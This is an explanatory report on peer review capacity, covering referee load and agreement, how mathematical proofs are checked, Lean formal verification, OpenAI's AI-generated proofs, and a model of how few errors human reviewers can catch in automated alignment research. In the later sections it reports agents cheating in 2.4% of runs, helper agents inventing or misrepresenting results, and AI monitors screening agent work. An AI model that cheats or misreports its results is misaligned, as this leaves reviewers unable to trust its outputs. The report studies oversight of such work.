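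Some researchers already do far more than 4.73 reviews a year. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates 25 to 32 a year from a survey of 120 people in that field, though people who answer such a survey may review more than their colleagues. Publons lists a few reviewers with over a thousand a year. At six hours each, a thousand reviews would take more than three working years, so these people must spend much less time on each one.

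Astronomers have some data on how the quality of reviews changes with load. Applicants for observing time on the ALMA telescope in Chile review one another's proposals in sets. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) found that reviewers with four sets wrote comments as helpful as those of reviewers with one. Comments were less helpful only among the 11 reviewers with five or more sets. The study compares light and heavy loads directly, but a proposal is shorter than a research paper, and a helpful comment need not identify an error.

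### Finding willing referees

Many researchers believe that referees are becoming less willing to review. Pellicori, Douxfils and colleagues write in *The Growing Demand for Peer Review* (2025) that many academics receive several review requests a week and that tired referees may miss critical flaws, but they give no measurements of either.

Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, tested that claim using the records of the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A*, which he helps to edit. From 2014 to 2021 the editors sent between 3.0 and 4.1 invitations per submission, with no significant change over time. Researchers answered invitations within about two days on average, and in every year at least 95% of those who agreed to review delivered a report. About a third of referees were late, and their average delay roughly doubled, which was the only measure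 that got worse.

This is one journal with about 140 submissions a year, and its editors know many of the referees personally. Zupanc cites a study by Fox and colleagues of six ecology and evolution journals, in which the share of invitations that led to a review fell at four and held steady at two. An ophthalmology journal with many more submissions also needed more invitations over time. At the journals where recruitment became harder, the average referee did not do more reviews for that journal, although requests from other journals may have increased. Fox and colleagues suspect that invitations from an editor work better than invitations from an assistant. If they are right, recruitment is harder partly because of how journals ask, and fatigue explains less than editors assume.

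### More hours and longer reports

Akers cites two studies of whether more time leads to a better review. In one, referees who spent four hours or more wrote better reviews. In the other, quality stopped improving after three hours.

Both could be right, for example if quality rises steadily for three hours and then stays flat. A comparison of everyone above four hours with everyone below would still favour the slower group, because the faster group includes people who spent only an hour. So the first study is weak evidence that the fourth hour helps. Referees also chose their own hours, as in the medical journal trials, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious. Neither result shows that referees find most of the errors in three hours, since a review can be clear, polite and useful to an editor while missing a serious flaw.

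A report's length is an even weaker guide. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues found that area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, gave higher ratings to longer reviews. But they also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with text that added no useful information, and people rated the padded versions more highly.

### Load at the machine-learning conferences

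Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers by a fixed deadline, so a rise in submissions reaches reviewers all at once. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled in three years, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to ICLR, the third large conference, grew by 68% in one year.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer |
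|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 20,518 | No figure |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | No figure |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 or 21,674 | About 4.2 |
| ICML 2026, main track | 23,918 | 17,310 | About 5.2 |

The last column gives the number of reviews per reviewer. ICLR has published two reviewer counts for 2026. The retrospective by ICLR (2026) reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, while a fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 21,674 reviewers, perhaps including some who never submitted a review.

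The load on each reviewer has not always risen with submissions. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021, or about 1.1 submissions per reviewer, and the ratio was almost the same in 2025. By the fact sheet's counts, submissions per reviewer at ICLR rose about 42% between 2025 and 2026.

NeurIPS kept pace with submissions by recruiting more reviewers, but organisers worry about whom they recruit. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers "has grown much more slowly" than submissions. ICML now requires qualified authors to review. The NeurIPS chairs expect larger recruitment drives to bring in less experienced people, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with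 the authors, while remaining silent or critical in private, and took this as a sign of fatigue. Inexperience may matter less than the chairs fear, since Akers reports that younger or less experienced referees at medical journals consistently wrote better reviews. However, a junior doctor may still know more about her field than a new doctoral student in machine learning does about theirs.

Checking the reviews has also become too much work for people. ICLR's chairs had more than 75,000 reviews in 2026 and concluded that human judgement alone could not consistently identify the poor ones. They ran two AI-text detectors on every review and alerted the area chairs when both flagged a review as entirely machine-written. In its 2027 submission policies, ICLR says researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce many more papers "than we can possibly review".

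### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. They picked papers at random, gave each one twice the usual number of reviewers and split the reviewers randomly between two copies of the paper. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

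The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. They would have disagreed on about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were on both lists, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate is lower than that because both committees rejected most papers. It also treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%.

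In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, so Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that growth had made decisions more arbitrary. But that experiment was small, with a margin of error from about 19% to 33%, so a modest change in either direction is still possible.

Two committees can disagree about a paper without either having missed something. When area chairs and their supervisors looked back at papers on which the committees had split, 48% of their answers described the paper as borderline. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw.

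Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated how often two ICLR committees would disagree about the same paper, without duplicating any reviews. He used public scores to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for every paper. The estimated disagreement was 20% to 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend, while submissions grew 24-fold. This is a preprint by one independent researcher. When he tested his method against the 2021 experiment, it underestimated disagreement (21.9% against the actual 26.6%), so his results are better evidence about the trend than about the level.

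Individual reviewers agree with each other even less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that, across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether conference reviews have got worse

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) calls the surge in submissions "undoubtedly the main reason" for a decline in review quality. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether review quality had declined. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each year at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language processing. Software scored each review on how much it contained, whether it asked for concrete changes and whether it tied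 its points to specific parts of the paper.

Neither the median score nor the scores of the worst tenth declined consistently. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest one reason researchers might still see a decline. If the share of bad reviews stays constant while the number of reviews doubles, twice as many authors receive a bad one.

Their scores agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings, but length raises the score, so AI-assisted padding could have hidden some decline in recent years. Another limitation is that NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review publish mostly the reviews of accepted papers. More importantly for checking research, the scores do not measure whether reviewers' criticisms were correct or which errors they missed. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. Nobody ran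 the same test when the conferences were smaller, so the result can't show whether reviewers used to catch more.

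## How mathematical proofs are refereed, and the hard cases

A mathematician refereeing a proof has nearly all the evidence in front of her and could in principle check every step, whereas a referee for a machine-learning conference usually has to trust that the authors ran the experiment they describe. In practice, mathematical referees check some steps closely and trust the rest, and specialists have gone years without noticing serious errors in published proofs.

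### What referees read closely

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, most of them editors of mathematics journals who also referee. Many began by saying they would not read a paper line by line. They first work out the outline of the proof and look for the steps that are new or where earlier attempts failed. One interviewee said they started a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent and simply believed the second part.

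Referees slow down when a result looks too strong for the method, or when the author suddenly gives less detail. To do this they rely on knowing where proofs in the field tend to go wrong, much as the medical referees knew to look at randomisation. They are therefore more likely to miss an error in a step that looks routine.

Authors leave out steps they expect readers to supply, because a complete proof would be too long to follow. So referees rarely find a plainly false line. More often they find a *gap*, where they cannot see how one line follows from another. Authors can usually fill it, but not always to the referee's satisfaction. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper neither of them believed, without finding a mistake.

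Referees also consider who wrote the paper. Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees check established authors' papers less strictly, though only in areas where those authors have a good record. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians six arguments, supposedly written by colleagues or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author.

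Few studies have examined how common thorough checking is. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered a question about detail, six thought referees should check all proofs in detail and five thought they should check some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, though these figures reflect the impressions of only about a dozen people. Greiffenhagen cites two other small studies with similar findings. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees typically do not check every detail, and Mejía-Ramos and Weber found in a survey of 54 respondents that practice varies widely.

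Readers of a published proof tend to rely on the journal, whose referee may have relied on the author. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians, who described reading published proofs in three ways. They trusted the authority of others who had read the proof, read it line by line, or read it as a set of modules that fit together. In a follow-up survey of 118 mathematicians, published under the same title in 2014, respondents said they commonly read published proofs for insight and not to check them. Dreher and Heinze (2018) cite the figure that 72% of the respondents often believe a proof is correct because a journal published it.

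All these studies except the one with supposed authors rely on what mathematicians say they do, which may be inaccurate. Mathematicians commonly say they skim a proof before reading it closely, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* tracked experts' eye movements as they read research papers and found no evidence of skimming.

### Hours per paper and the single referee

Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that they spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, somewhat longer than referees in other fields report. Several had spent far more. One said 50 hours was not unusual, and another had once spent about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing a single paper. The editors in Geist's survey expected referees to spend from 5 to 80 hours checking correctness.

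Checking a proof takes so long that editors usually ask only one referee. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* describes how top journals save referees' time by first asking senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on a paper's importance. The editor looks for somebody, often younger, to check the proof only if those opinions are favourable. One interviewee said that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details.

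Many mathematicians want more than one expert's word before they rely on a result. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit, arguing that experts check proofs in different ways, so each one who finds no error lowers the chance that the proof contains a serious one.

Geist and colleagues also measured how far referees agree, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.78 at one mathematical conference and averaged 0.13 at four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. But Löwe, a co-author of that study, later concluded that agreement statistics cannot show that mathematics is exceptional. Two referees would also agree if they both trusted a famous author.

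### The gap in Wiles's proof

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* appointed six referees and divided the 200-page manuscript among them. Nick Katz, Wiles's colleague at Princeton, spent the summer checking his part with another mathematician and emailed Wiles questions daily. Greiffenhagen recounts that Wiles could easily answer most of them, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles had not justified an estimate that the whole argument needed. He and his former student Richard Taylor found a way round the problem in September 1994, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 1995.

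Katz had already heard the flawed argument in a lecture course that Wiles gave before the announcement, and had noticed nothing wrong. In the lectures he had to keep up with Wiles, but as a referee he could stop at each step until he understood it. Finding the gap took two specialists a summer, even though Wiles answered their questions within a day or so. Few ordinary papers receive nearly this much attention.

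### Twelve referees for the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998, after working with his student Samuel Ferguson. He had reduced the problem to several thousand possible arrangements and used computers to rule them out by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

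The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003, after four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The journal published a shortened version in 2005. Nobody could test the 99% figure against a record of similar judgements.

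Hales also faced this problem as a reader. Geist and colleagues quote him on Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page preprint, whose main theorem is fundamental to its field. Hales thought he would be very fortunate to work through the preprint in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it.

In 2003 Thomas Hales started a project to have computers check his entire proof of the Kepler conjecture, both the text and the calculations. He estimated that it would take 20 person-years. In 2010 he and his collaborators published a list of corrections to the original proof, none of which involved a fatal error, and they finished the computer check in August 2014. The referees had been right about the theorem, although the text they passed contained errors.

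### Errors in Voevodsky's papers

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that supplied part of the foundation for his best-known work. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the error. In 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated. He proved a weaker version that was enough for every application and published the correction in 2006.

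The other error was in a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true, but could not say which step of the proof was wrong. Voevodsky went on believing the result until 2013.

Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees describe the same habit. This habit weakens the case for adding more readers, because the seminar groups may all have trusted the same step.

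Voevodsky's lemma is also a counterexample to the belief, held by many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees, that errors in important papers soon come to light because other people use the results. The applications needed only the weaker lemma, so they never produced a contradiction that would have made somebody look again.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor. Roughly, the conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, so 32 is only slightly larger. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture with a theory he had built over many years. Few other mathematicians knew the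 theory well enough to judge the proof, and most of those who attended workshops on it came away unconvinced or unable to follow it.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that Corollary 3.12, a step in the third of his four papers, was not justified and that the proof therefore failed. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by simplifying it too far. In 2021 a journal published by his institute printed the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still do not regard the conjecture as proved.

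Both sides of this dispute understand number theory and have had years to make their case. More hours from ordinary referees would not have settled it, because the obstacle was learning a theory that almost nobody else used. The researchers who received theoretical work from swarms of AI agents may face a similar obstacle with some of it.

### How ordinary papers differ from famous ones

These cases cannot show how often referees miss errors in ordinary papers. Famous proofs tend to be longer and harder, which makes refereeing look less reliable than it usually is, but they also receive far more scrutiny, which makes it look more reliable. Editors gave Wiles's proof six referees and Hales's proof twelve, whereas most papers get one. Greiffenhagen concludes that most papers, even at top journals, do not receive much scrutiny.

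Greiffenhagen notes that serious mistakes at top journals become stories that mathematicians tell one another, which he takes as a sign that they are rare. That is reasonable evidence for papers that people use. It is weak evidence for papers that nobody reads after publication, because only errors that somebody finds can become stories, and an error in an unread paper can remain unnoticed indefinitely.

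Older counts do not help much either. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of known errors does not show what share of papers contain errors. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, half-jokingly, that half of all printed mathematics papers contain flaws. A trial with planted errors would be a better guide, but it would have to include both long and short proofs, since referees seem to read them differently.

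A weakly refereed theorem can still be true. Geist and colleagues describe how the economics journal *Econometrica* handled the Arrow–Debreu theorem, a mathematical result about markets, in 1953. One reviewer, a mathematician, strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper based on a report a few lines long and comments from an associate editor who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem.

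### What a proof assistant checks

Voevodsky's errors frightened him into working on *proof assistants*, programs that check mathematical arguments step by step. Lean is now the best known. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, often with automated tools that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel tests each one against fixed logical rules. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof, so a gap cannot get through even if the missing step looks plausible or the author is famous.

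The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the author meant to prove. Suppose she has shown that two whole numbers *a* and *b* always differ by less than 10, and enters this as *a* − *b* < 10, using Lean's type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. That type has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 1,000 as 0. If *a* is always the smaller number, the formal claim is trivially true even when the two are a million apart, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A formal theorem can also begin with conditions that no object satisfies, and any conclusion follows from such conditions.

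Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and check the assumptions the proof relies on, which Lean can list. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, so researchers hope that formal proof might save reviewers' time in alignment research too. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line about whole numbers, but for a theorem in modern geometry, the definitions alone can take a specialist a long time to read.

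Scholze, one of the critics of Mochizuki's proof, has used Lean on his own work. In December 2020 he publicly asked for help formalising a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not sure of the proof and doubted that referees would check it closely enough. A group led by Johan Commelin finished the formalisation in July 2022. They also proved familiar facts about their formal definitions, so that outsiders could check that the definitions meant what their names suggested.

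### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Formalising a proof used to take people years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, as both a written proof and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and according to OpenAI's proof it can.

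According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in 17 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, too many for anyone to check the result by reading them.

A reader can examine the 166-page written proof and the formal statement, which are both much shorter. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four precise statements, two of which say that the flow can break down. A specialist needs to confirm that the Lean theorem matches one of these statements, including its conditions on smoothness and energy.

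Opinion on the proof's correctness moved quickly in OpenAI's favour. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

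The institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Its rules require publication in a refereed journal and then a two-year wait, during which other mathematicians can look for errors. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. An advisory group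 of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports, based on the repository, that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of the formalised results.

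Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are 2.4% of the collection, which is a minimum and not an error rate, because nobody can have read most of the collection in a day.

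Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If outside experts found it, specialists had started checking the work almost at once. If the audit found it, the episode is no evidence of how fast outsiders can find errors, and OpenAI could have run the audit before publishing.

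Little has been published about what mathematicians have checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) has the most specific account. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, found seven of them relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

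At eight to ten hours per manuscript, with one referee each, the whole collection would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours to referee, or three to four working years. If only a quarter of the manuscripts deserve attention, as Buzzard's sample suggests, it would take about one year. A whole profession could manage that, but few people can referee any particular manuscript, and it still took work to find the very short list that Buzzard picked out. Even the summaries run to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said going through them was overwhelming.

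The usual shortcuts also work badly here. Referees save time by trusting authors with a good record, and this model has almost none. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, which makes him less likely to use the result and find any error in it.

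Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. If it included the failed attempts, mathematicians could see how often the model had presented a wrong proof as correct, and decide how closely to read its other proofs.

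## Reviewer capacity set against the output of automated alignment research

OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts in one batch. AI agents that do alignment research can produce more than twice as many pieces of work in a few days, and can repeat this whenever someone pays for the computing. Nobody has measured what share of the errors in that work human reviewers would catch. The evidence on reading time and error detection allows a rough calculation, which first requires a figure for output.

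### What the agents have produced

In its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on nine agents that worked a total of 800 hours, or $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training the models they experimented on. Anthropic's researchers thought that the number of ideas might make up for the agents' weaker sense of which ideas were promising. If so, the bottleneck in alignment research would move from having ideas to evaluating them. The researchers also concluded that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

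*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August study, which covered ten failures: deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, answering disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, inventing facts, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a goal and hiding uncertainty. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and proposed between 44 and 221 training methods per failure. Each of the 1,601 monitored runs produced one method, including the 2.4% of runs that the researchers excluded for cheating.

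The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a "mini-paper" before training a model. The mini-paper gave the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data source and the settings. The agent could not change the mini-paper after seeing the result, which stopped it from inventing a better rationale.

No method had to wait for a person to read its mini-paper. One AI monitor approved the code, and another rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. People checked the tests instead, looking at roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for every test they considered using. With four to six tests per failure, that comes to at least 2,000 short items. This number would have been the same if the agents had proposed 16,000 methods, which is why the study could run so fast. However,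 any fault the tests and monitors cannot detect stays in the methods unless somebody reads them.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which one person could read in a working week at a minute each. The reader could tell whether any example was objectionable, but would learn much less about how the whole set affects a model.

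These are single experiments, and companies already run agents on a larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. They did all kinds of research and engineering, of which alignment research was only a part. During a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development went to safety work, which Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes more narrowly as safety monitoring. If the agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600 would have been doing safety work, though computing power is a poor guide to the number of agents.

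The number of agents also does not determine the number of outputs. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, which is one output, whereas five agents in the August study typically proposed about 150 methods. The 30,000 figure therefore shows that a company could produce very large amounts of alignment research, but not that it does.

In Mint, Anthropic reports that its software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour and does not check whether the research is right.

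### What it took to judge two papers

Most of the methods in the August study were small variations that a program could score, but a paper on an open question needs a different kind of checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with unpublished NeurIPS submissions for their central research questions and gave each question to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8 and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

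One question, from alignment research, is whether people can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing the model. The other is how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

The reviewers filled in a conference review form, which asks for a summary, specific strengths and weaknesses, and scores. They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their main objections concerned design and interpretation. The traits in the first paper appeared hand-picked. The agent that produced the second tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap". He also noticed that parts of the paper repeated earlier work, which a reviewer from outside the field might have missed.

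Kirgis and colleagues write that grading at this depth requires experts on the question to spend "days on the review", which is why they studied only two papers. The agents' writing made reviewing harder. The researchers had already asked the agents to make their drafts more accessible, but Nguyen still found it impossible to tell quickly what was important. David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, said its hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

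The team went through the code and the agents' logs and found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had caught all five before submission. If it had missed one, the two reviewers might not have been able to detect it from the manuscript alone.

The two scores are weak evidence about AI research in general because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. The time spent on review is more useful here, and these biases affect it less. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget, while each review took an expert days. The papers were also bad enough to reject confidently, and a nearly correct paper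 would probably take longer to review.

### A simple capacity calculation

The rest of this comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. Most of the inputs are invented round numbers, and the others come from research in different fields.

If *R* reviewers each have *h* hours a week and spend *T* hours on an output, their weekly capacity is

$$C = \frac{R \times h}{T}$$

Suppose an organisation has 50 reviewers who each review for 20 hours a week. At six hours per output, a typical figure from the surveys of referees, they can check about 167 outputs a week. One team of five agents in the August study could produce about 150 methods in two days, which would take the reviewers nearly a full week to check.

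If agents deliver 1,670 outputs a week, close to the total for the whole August study, reviewers can check 10% of them. If reviewers find 29% of the errors in the outputs they read, as referees did with major errors in the *BMJ* training trial, they catch about 3% of all errors (0.10 × 0.29). If a careful review takes two full days instead of six hours, they can check only about 62 outputs a week, and coverage falls below 4%.

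The 3% is probably too low, because it combines a reading time of six hours per output with the detection rate of the *BMJ* referees, who found 29% of the errors in about two hours. Reviewers who read for six hours should find more errors, and reviewers who read for two hours could cover three times as many outputs. A better calculation would let the detection rate vary with reading time.

### Letting detection rise with reading time

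The simplest assumption is that a reviewer has the same chance of noticing any remaining error in each minute of reading. She finds many errors early on and fewer later, because fewer remain. After *t* hours her detection rate is

$$d(t) = 1 - e^{-kt}$$

where *k* measures how quickly she finds errors. If referees spent 1.9 hours on a paper and found 29% of the major errors, *k* is about 0.18 per hour:

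$$k = \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.29)}{1.9} \approx 0.18$$

With this value, she finds 30% of the errors in two hours, 66% in six and 83% in ten. On the second paper, the trial's untrained and trained groups give separate values between about 0.15 and 0.22. Cole's readers, who found 4.7% of the discrepancies in a median of 20 minutes, give 0.14. The agreement is reassuring but may be a coincidence, because the readers and errors differed greatly between the two trials. Neither trial assigned reading times, so the figures for six and ten hours are guesses based on the formula's shape. The Lucent inspections support the general shape, since each extra hour of preparation yielded fewer faults than the one before.

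The 50 reviewers have 1,000 hours a week between them, which the formulas call *H*. If they spread these hours evenly over *N* outputs and each output contains one error, they catch

$$N\left(1 - e^{-kH/N}\right)$$

errors a week. The table shows what happens as output grows.

| Outputs per week | Reading time for each | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
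| 100 | 10 hours | 83% | 83 | 17 |
| 500 | 2 hours | 30% | 151 | 349 |
| 1,670 | 36 minutes | 10% | 171 | 1,499 |
| 16,700 | 3.6 minutes | 1% | 179 | 16,521 |

The number of errors caught levels off at *k* × *H*, which is 180. This happens because 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x when x is small, so the expression above becomes *N* × *kH*/*N*, and *N* cancels out. A reviewer who spends only a few minutes on each output is already finding errors at her fastest rate. Beyond about 1,670 outputs a week, almost every additional error goes unnoticed, and the share caught falls towards zero.

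Under this model, reviewers should always skim everything. At 1,670 outputs, reading each for 36 minutes catches 10% of the errors, while reading a tenth of them for six hours each catches only 6.6%. Skimming everything is hard to accept as advice for research. A reviewer with 3.6 minutes per paper could barely find out what it claims, and would have little chance of noticing that its conclusion does not follow.

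### Time needed to understand the work

A more realistic model includes a fixed time, *c*, that a reviewer needs to understand an output before she can find anything wrong with it. Each review then takes *c* + *t* hours, and if there are more outputs than the reviewers can read, they catch

$$\frac{H}{c+t}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

errors a week. This number is highest when

$$e^{kt} = 1 + k(c + t)$$

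A reviewer does better to move on from a paper once she would find errors in it more slowly than her average rate for the whole week, counting the time it takes to understand each new paper.

The table gives the best checking time for different values of *c*, with *k* still at 0.18 and 1,670 outputs a week. Keeping *k* the same treats the *BMJ* referees as needing almost no time to understand their papers. This is roughly fair, because the researchers chose papers that all the referees could follow.

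| Time to understand | Best checking time | Outputs read per week | Errors found in those outputs | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.2 hours | 370 | 33% | 7.3% |
| 1 hour | 3.0 hours | 248 | 42% | 6.2% |
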